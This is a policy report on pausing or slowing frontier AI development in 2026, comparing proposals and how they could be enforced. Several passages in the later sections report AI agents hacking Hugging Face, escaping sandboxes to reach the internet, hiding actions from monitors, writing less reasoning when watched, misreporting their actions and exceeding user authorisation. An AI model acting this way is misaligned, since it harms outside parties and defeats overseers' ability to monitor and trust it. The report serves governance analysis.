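A twelve-month joint pause ends before the clock runs out in the main example, but not in the last four rows of the table. It also fails if the countries face the much larger dangers of Gan's takeoff scenario. Early in the pause, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to a rival's secret advance, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the clock runs out at month 10.4, before the twelve months are up.

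Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in the scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the example implies.

The time limit constrains long pauses more than delay in general. Two countries could agree on several short pauses, and the leader would regain part of its lead between them. That might keep an agreement worthwhile for longer, but Gan doesn't model this kind of agreement.

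### How Washington and Beijing answered the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, he thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of that length is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead, and two years is twice the estimated catch-up time. Amodei accepted that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

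The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI quickly supported the call, while those of Meta and Nvidia resisted it. The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown limited to American companies would put them at a disadvantage, but one that also bound China would preserve their lead. China has the opposite interest because it appears to be closing the gap and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. A limit now would stop it just as its advantages grow.

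China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times described it as a Cold War plan to contain China. The analyst Lizzi Lee, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Gan's results show why this conflict is hard to avoid. Chip controls and better protection of American models would let the United States stop alone for longer, but China sees them as a reason to distrust a joint slowdown.

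Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for slower development. But Chinese officials acknowledge some of the same dangers. In an updated safety framework, the country's internet regulator calls for monitoring whether AI could advance beyond human control.

President Trump called the fears a hoax and said the United States had to beat China. At the United Nations later that month, he rejected the calls for international cooperation that Amodei and Altman had made there, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*. According to the article, companies can't slow down because of rival companies, and countries face the same problem with rival countries.

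Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but they negotiated no broader framework for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026). Afterward, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November.

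Before those talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither the incident channel nor the shared methods would limit how fast either country develops AI.

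## Does using delay now leave less of it for later?

The comparisons so far assume that the total delay available is twelve months, however it is used. A country that slows down alone faces such a limit, because its rivals eventually catch up. If its rivals pause too, it is less clear what would limit the total.

### What could run out

In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace describes a common belief that there is a limited stock of "pausing credit", which would be used up after a few months of pause. Grace doubts this. One reader replied that people who speak of a few months usually mean the leader's head start over rivals that don't pause. The reader knew nobody who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.

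Davidson treated pauses as limited because irresponsible developers might catch up and because people alive today want to live long enough to benefit from advanced AI. An international agreement could remove the first limit but not the second.

Political will is harder to treat as a fixed stock, because a pause could either use it up or add to it. Davidson worries that if an early pause produces nothing useful, people will be less willing to pause again. He thinks a pause just after GPT-4 would have had this effect, because it would have achieved almost nothing. Bostrom shares this worry and adds that people who call for a pause may lose credibility even if nobody listens, because no catastrophe follows. A critic accepts that a pause in 2023 might have looked pointless afterward, but thinks this is unlikely for one in 2026.

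### The case for a first pause

Wei Dai asked Davidson why there could be only one pause. A first pause would set a precedent and leave behind the institutions needed to run another. If developers resumed only once they could build AI that was aligned and good at philosophy and strategy, that AI would also make later pauses more productive.

Davidson agreed that a pause now might make a later one more likely, but doubted that developers could meet Dai's condition with today's AI. The condition also has no time limit, so a first pause lasting until developers met it could use up far more than twelve months. Dai accepted that if people have the willpower for only one short pause, it is unclear when they should use it.

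Grace's argument is more practical. Governments can't stop AI development the moment they decide to, so a pause planned for the last possible moment will probably come too late. Many people also don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a successful one would show them that it can be done. Grace would rather governments not try their first pause when everything depends on it.

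One reader thought the main obstacle was instead that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, though that is changing fast. The reader also pointed out that governments can build most of what a pause would require without pausing. They should urgently plan how to verify one, even if the best time to pause is more than a year away. This preparation uses none of the delay budget, but it can't show whether countries would keep to an agreement.

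That matters because countries' willingness to pause may depend on what they expect from each other. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, gives an example in which the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if another country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have good reason to rush if the other country is rushing, but you may do better to hold back if it is holding back. If both countries kept to a first pause, each would have a reason to expect restraint next time. If one of them cheated, a second pause would be much harder to agree on.

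Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that trying to time a pause perfectly makes it harder to agree on any pause. Davidson took this argument seriously. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, but he supports efforts to bring a pause closer and thinks a world about to pause would be better than the current one.

### Does doing something once make it easier to repeat?

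Readers of Grace's post on the forum LessWrong tested the idea of precedent against COVID-19. One doubted that countries are as well prepared for a pandemic now as they were in 2020, given how divisive the restrictions became. Scientists learned a lot, but many people came to view the measures more negatively, and opponents have since had years to organise. The reader concluded that a first attempt helps only if people consider it effective, fair and worthwhile, both during it and afterward.

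Others thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life, while most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. The pandemic also left programmes worth copying, such as Operation Warp Speed, which produced vaccines quickly in the US. And if the next virus were visibly deadlier, people would respond to that danger rather than to their memories of the last pandemic. The same could be true of AI, since a second pause would probably involve more dangerous systems than the first.

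The first reader was much less sure that the lesson applied to AI at all. Another thought there was about a 50 percent chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. That reader worried most about a pause while risk was low, which might let China catch up or let powerful opponents argue, probably correctly, that the pause had achieved little.

Together, these comments suggest that a first attempt can improve a government's ability to act while reducing the public's willingness to let it. An early pause of AI research would be easier on the public than a lockdown, but its benefits would be harder to see.

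### Two cases of restraint

Scientists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974–75, and strict guidelines then replaced the halt. This supports Dai's view that a first stop can leave lasting institutions. But the scientists never had to stop a second time, so the case doesn't show whether a second halt would have been easier.

In June 2026, the US government restrained AI companies twice within two weeks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and the government restricted it on 12 June. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government's order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both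 models off for everyone.

On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American institutions use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes this as the start of a regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that this time the government had requested the limit rather than ordered it. The government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them.

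The second restraint followed quickly and met less resistance, as Grace would expect. But precedent may not have been the reason, because President Trump had signed an order that month creating a voluntary system for government access to new models before release. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step and said that this level of government control should not become permanent.

One forum reader regarded the restrictions as a pause and predicted that they would produce nothing of value for safety. By the time the restrictions ended, Anthropic had fixed the weakness and begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how serious such weaknesses are. This result is modest, but people could see what the restrictions were for and what had to happen before they ended, which would not have been true of the pause after GPT-4 that Davidson imagined.

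The restrictions covered the release of models, not their development, so they used little or none of the delay budget. Some readers still took them as evidence that governments can act faster than Grace thinks. One guessed that just telling the big American developers to stop would achieve about 80 percent of what a proper pause would, and that the details could follow. Others replied that an emergency stop might come after a model was already dangerous.

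A first pause might also never end. One reader argued that nuclear power regulators had no incentive except to prevent accidents, and that an agency created to pause AI would likewise pause it forever. On this view, the first pause would remove any limit on the total delay. The philosopher Toby Ord sees some advantage in having no set end date. In an interview with Wiblin, he preferred a moratorium to a pause because a moratorium continues until society decides to end it, whereas development resumes automatically after a pause.

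### Promising now to pause later

A conditional pause is a commitment to stop if tests show a stated danger. In the 2023 debate on pausing, one contributor proposed testing whether an AI could copy itself and operate without human help. If the AI completed, say, 80 percent of the subtasks this requires with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to stop making it more capable until the developer could show that the danger would not arise. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett defends the same principle, that developers need to pause only if they have evidence that a model is dangerous.

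This approach saves the delay until there is a visible reason to use it. It is also easier to agree on, since nobody has to give up anything they are already doing and most people accept that developers shouldn't build very dangerous AI. The contributor expected the pause to last longer as well, because stronger models would provide clearer evidence of danger and make people more willing to pause. If so, waiting could increase the budget of delay.

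Events in 2026 partly support this. When Davidson wrote in the question-and-answer thread announced that April in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026), he thought the world was very far from pausing. Later that year, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* described a pause or slowdown as pretty likely after a series of incidents, especially the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. The heads of several leading companies then called for a slowdown, but President Trump rejected it. Evidence of danger had changed many minds in the industry, but it had not changed government policy.

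Conditional pauses also need preparation. Another participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that even narrow arms control treaties between two countries take years to negotiate. If governments begin negotiating only when a model fails its test, the pause may come years too late.

Carlsmith would apply restraint at each new level of capability, with safety standards that developers can realistically meet before moving to the next. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause that solves the problem, after which the race resumes as before. Regulators would keep weighing the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks, and might relax the standards if developers outside the agreement were catching up. The total delay would depend on what regulators found at each level instead of being fixed at the start.

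### The cost of pausing grows too

A critic of the 2023 proposal replied that the length of a pause depends on its cost as well as the danger. A fivefold increase in the scale of future AI might automate another 1 to 7 percent of a country's economy, so even a month's delay could be very expensive. The critic also expected competition to keep getting worse, so a long pause would be easier early on. The contributor thought that fear of danger influences governments more than lost growth does, as the COVID lockdowns showed, but was more worried that governments would come to see powerful AI as vital to national security.

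Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives further reasons to expect a pause to be harder once AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Companies would lose far more money by stopping then and would lobby harder against it. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, because capability progress is easier to measure. Secret projects would also be much harder to detect if one person in a garage could do work that used to take a team of experts.

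Dickens also doubts that a leading company could judge the risk fairly at that stage. Stopping would certainly lose the company profits, while the harm from continuing is uncertain, so its managers will be tempted to believe that continuing is safe. But AI may have taken many people's jobs by then, and Dickens thinks, and hopes, that this could create enough political will to outweigh the financial incentive to continue.

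Anthropic's conditional pause shows how such a promise can fail. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

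Anthropic (2026) dropped this commitment from the new version of the policy it published on 24 February. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Some observers concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

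The company dropped the promise after less than three years, for much the same reason that the 2023 critic had given. A company's promise to delay later therefore can't be relied on.

### When an early pause is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on precedent. Suppose governments have a total of twelve months of delay and can use three of them to pause now. If they wait, they have a 50 percent chance of managing a full twelve-month pause later. Let r be the value of a late month relative to an early one, and q the chance of a later pause if they pause now. Months within the same pause count equally.

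If the early pause uses up three months of the budget, pausing now is better when

3 + 9rq > 12r × 0.5

If the later pause can still last twelve months, the 9 becomes a 12. The table shows how large q has to be in each case.

| Value of a late month compared with an early one | Chance needed if nine months remain | Chance needed if twelve months remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33% | 25% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 38% |
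| Ten times as much | 63% | 48% |

Davidson guesses that a late month of delay is worth ten times as much as an early one. If that is right and the total amount of delay is fixed, the early pause is worth taking only if it raises the chance of a later one from 50 to at least 63 percent. If the total is not fixed, the early pause is worth taking even if it lowers that chance to 48 percent. If early months are instead worth as much as late ones, governments should pause now unless doing so badly damages the chance of a later pause.

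The answer also depends on how likely a later pause already was. With a fixed budget and late months worth ten times as much as early ones, an early pause isn't worthwhile if governments already have more than a 78 percent chance of pausing later, however much the precedent raises that chance. If the chance is only 10 percent, the early pause breaks even without raising it, because three certain months now have the same expected value as the three late months they replace, which are worth ten times as much but are only 10 percent likely to happen.

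## How do existing proposals distribute delay, and can they be enforced?

Proposals for slowing AI range from making companies wait a few weeks before using each new model in their own research to halting development worldwide, possibly for decades. They also differ in what an inspector would have to check. An inspector can fairly easily see whether a large training run has stopped, but stopping one run may hardly slow progress. Governments mainly want to limit the risk that companies create, but that risk is the hardest thing to measure.

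### A halt of years or decades

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Training some of the models that existed in 2025 had already taken more, including China's DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

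The treaty would concentrate the delay early, at roughly the level AI has reached when its members sign. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Enforcement also gets harder once a dangerous model exists, since inspectors then have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. During the wait, chips spread to more places and governments may build secret data centres.

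The halt has no end date. Countries might lift it once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving such problems, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there was a global project that all sides could monitor. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might also be too short. They would prepare for a long halt because leaders could still end it early.

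Plan A, the ten-year delay by the US and China, is partly spread out and partly concentrated. Controlled progress continues until AI reaches the level of top human experts, and capability then stays there from 2035 to 2040. About half of the delay is therefore a late pause.

When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario on a forum, a project member wrote that a decades-long halt (Plan S in the scenario) might be even better. A commenter preferred to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

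### An extra year or many years?

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the AI employees' July appeal to the US government, says that society may need the option to buy time but doesn't say how much. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

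Two months later, Amodei put the amount at an "extra year or two". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. Amodei compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models offer almost endless material for research.

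He also worried that little time was left. He thought that if AI agents as badly aligned as those in OpenAI's July incident became more capable, they might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. By that estimate, an extra year would at least double the time available to prevent it.

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a way to gain some of that time. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version.

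In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project supported the waiting period but thought it far too short. Lifland modelled its effect on two milestones. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Waiting period for each model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
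|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei's proposed rule would therefore provide much less than the year or two he considers valuable. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, twelve months of total delay would require a wait of six or seven months per model. Roughly half of the delay comes after AI has taken over AI research, so a waiting period spreads the delay out but still puts much of it near the end. That suits people who expect late research to be the most productive, although in Gan's model a similar rule can raise total risk.

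Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Although this is longer than a 14-day wait, Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime.

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much total delay is needed. Amodei wrote in the second essay that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland expects an international agreement to be necessary.

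Some of this disagreement is about whether the goal is to reduce the risk greatly or to make it very small. Amodei hoped a year or two could reduce it greatly. Cutting a 75 percent risk to 25 percent would do that, but 25 percent is not very small. Neither side has measured how much a year of research would achieve.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate a long joint slowdown. If China were determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Under this plan, an early pause that produces no safety research can still be useful if it makes an agreement more likely. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

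In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects mainly to China getting ahead or to pausing at all.

### Starting with the simplest rule

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a set of measures for American companies, in order of difficulty. The government would first require companies to temporarily stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this pause is to make companies use all their compute to serve customers. The group thinks the government could do this with almost no preparation. It sees the pause as a stopgap, and would consider skipping it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far off.

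Companies would then resume training under one of two rules. With compute floors, they might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. With a lag, they could automate AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The lag would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

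Eventually, the government would limit each company's risk directly. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. They could also advance quickly when they had strong evidence that doing so was safe, and so spend more time with capable AI.

Calero, who would use a cap and a tax on research compute, puts the delay in the critical window. The table compares these proposals.

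| Proposal | Where the delay falls | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | All at an early level | Agreement led by the US and China | Strong evidence that superintelligence would be safe |
| Plan A | Slow rise, then five years at top-expert level | Action by the US and China | The year 2040, in the scenario |
| Lifland's preferred course | Pause now, then a long slowdown | A decision to act as soon as possible | High confidence in safe methods, or a determined rival |
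| AI Futures Project's domestic rules | Short pause, then spread out | Government order | A better rule or an international agreement |
| Amodei's waiting period | Spread over new generations of AI | Each much more capable model | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Calero's cap and tax | Mostly in the critical window | Signs of catastrophe, mass unemployment or runaway progress | Further preparation achieves little |

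### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI has tried a small version of a conditional pause. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached that level in hacking. The company would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

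The July incident, in which other OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, had already led to a partial stop. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. It was still on hold in mid-September, when Astra was available to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

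OpenAI spent much of the time on containment. Engineers isolated the environments where models run code, cut more of them off from the internet and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. They also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain capability. If the system flags a serious violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

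The company also extended its alignment training to more stages, for example to make models more honest about what they have done. But when it announced the changes, much of its research was still waiting to move to more secure systems, although it moved safety and alignment work first. A pause for security reasons can also delay safety research if that research runs on the same computers as the paused work.

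A second stop followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the stop, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and engineers fixed the flaws before training resumed.

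The two stops in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total. They won't necessarily delay dangerous AI by that long, because other research continued during at least the first stop, and faster progress afterward can make up for lost time.

The time produced better containment, but it didn't settle whether the model was safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that after the first stop, outside testers found that Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

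OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, the model didn't always report its actions accurately or stay within what users had authorised. The decision was about release, so it may not have slowed development.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

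Anthropic's six-week postponement is even harder to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that the company's products kept appearing on schedule. The post accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But measuring a delay requires a reliable record of what the company would otherwise have done.

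### What inspectors would have to observe

Each rule depends on a different kind of evidence.

| Rule | What an inspector must observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | Whether chips are training new models or running existing ones | Hidden chips |
| Limit on single training runs | Total operations in each run | Better algorithms need fewer operations |
| Floor, cap or tax on uses of compute | How much compute goes to each use | Research disguised as something else |
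| Waiting period or lag | Which models staff use for AI research, and when training ended | Telling capability research from safety research |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Results on capability tests over time | Models trained for the tests |
| Risk threshold | Evidence on alignment, security and monitoring | Experts disagree about what the evidence shows |

A pause is relatively easy to check inside a known data centre, but a treaty also has to deal with undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. It would be illegal to keep a group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

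Suppose each of those chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses half of that. A hidden group of 16 would then need about four years to finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations. But the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for four years, the same capability would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, and the 16 chips could finish in 18 days.

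Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for inspectors to interview. A twelve-month pause depends less on such restrictions, because if algorithms improved at the past rate, the computation needed would fall only threefold. A single discovery could still undermine the pause. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

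When research is restricted, inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn how to cheat. Readers of Plan A debated such restrictions. One wanted to forbid researchers to share new methods and to let only people with security clearance see them, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader noted that if both governments learned of a very efficient method, each could use it in secret.

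To check compute shares, inspectors don't need to understand the research, but they do have to sort it into categories. Calero suggests using the records companies already keep, and checking them by subtracting the compute that serves customers from all the compute the company owns. If a company has 100 units of compute and customers use 60, research can have used at most 40.

A dishonest company could label research as customer service or split itself into several firms with a separate allowance each. Even an honest company would find some cases unclear, such as producing artificial training data. Calero would count any computation whose results help research, including failed experiments. A limit on single training runs provides a second check, because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

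The AI Futures Project proposes checking the safety share of compute by having companies publish all the code and results it produces, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project really concerned safety, and companies would have little reason to secretly use this compute for capability work because rivals could read what they published.

Waiting periods leave more to judgement. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what qualifies. An auditor can establish when a model finished training, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer used the model to make a safety test or to improve its successor, and sometimes the same work does both.

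The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the rate of progress directly with an index that combines many tests, some of them private so that companies can't train for them. The project would use the index to adjust compute floors, so a moderate error in the index wouldn't immediately stop or release a company. A model could make the index less reliable by recognising the tests and performing below its ability.

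A risk threshold comes closest to the real goal, but assessors can't measure risk directly. The AI Futures Project warned in August that governments could make such judgements incompetently or abuse them. It still considered the threshold probably the best rule in the long run, but Lifland wrote in December that limits on research compute were more promising for now. Amodei prefers to block models whose capabilities have advanced further than their safety and security. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough to stop an unwilling company from complying while revealing little.

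Independent evaluators who work permanently inside companies could help enforce most of these rules. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic committed to giving them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz reports that the access has so far fallen short of that promise because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

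### Is a pause easier to enforce than an adjustable limit?

A pause is easier to check if it bans all improvement of frontier models, because auditors then don't have to determine whether a company stayed within an allowance. But the simplest version, in which the company uses all its compute to serve customers, also stops its own safety research, which provides most of the pause's benefit in Gan's model. If the pause allows safety research, auditors have to distinguish it from capability research.

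A pause also becomes harder to enforce over time. Calero notes that as chips and algorithms improve, more companies and countries can exceed the permitted level, and each has more to gain by doing so. A slowdown reduces this pressure somewhat by letting the permitted level rise.

Calero favours adjustable limits mainly because nobody knows where the danger begins. A hard cap suits harms that appear suddenly, such as a loss of control over AI, while a tax suits harms that grow gradually, because companies can keep their most valuable uses of compute and give up the rest. Regulators who set a cap know how much compute companies will use but not what it will cost them, whereas regulators who set a tax know the cost but not the amount of compute. Calero would combine a cap on research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap.

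Governments may be too slow to adjust limits, however. Calero suggests limits that tighten automatically when test results or measures of research speed pass a set value. Governments could also start with a weak limit, which would be easier to pass, and tighten it later. But officials who already have the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better.

Calero accepts that a pause is the better choice under some conditions:

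- The harm appears suddenly as capability rises.
- Time close to dangerous AI isn't much more useful than earlier time.
- No reliable signs show where the danger begins.
- Preparation takes so long that a slowdown can't provide enough time.

Scher and colleagues believe there are no reliable warning signs and that preparation may take decades, so their preference for a halt is consistent with Calero's reasoning. Amodei expects current models to be informative and thinks a year or two would help greatly, which favours a slowdown. Much of the disagreement over whether to halt or slow down therefore comes from different expectations about how much warning people will get.

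OpenAI's tests of Astra gave warning of dangerous hacking ability before the model's release, early enough for the company to stop and improve its security. Outside testers then couldn't establish whether the model would use that ability safely. In this case, test results could have triggered a limit that tightens as capability rises, but a limit that required proof of alignment would have had to stay in force or be lifted on a guess.

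A rule on compute shares can also combine a pause with a slowdown. Regulators could set the share for capability research at zero, with the freed compute going to published safety work, then raise it in steps to resume development. If new evidence alarmed them, they could return it to zero. Auditors would measure the same share throughout, so the first pause would prepare them to enforce the slowdown.
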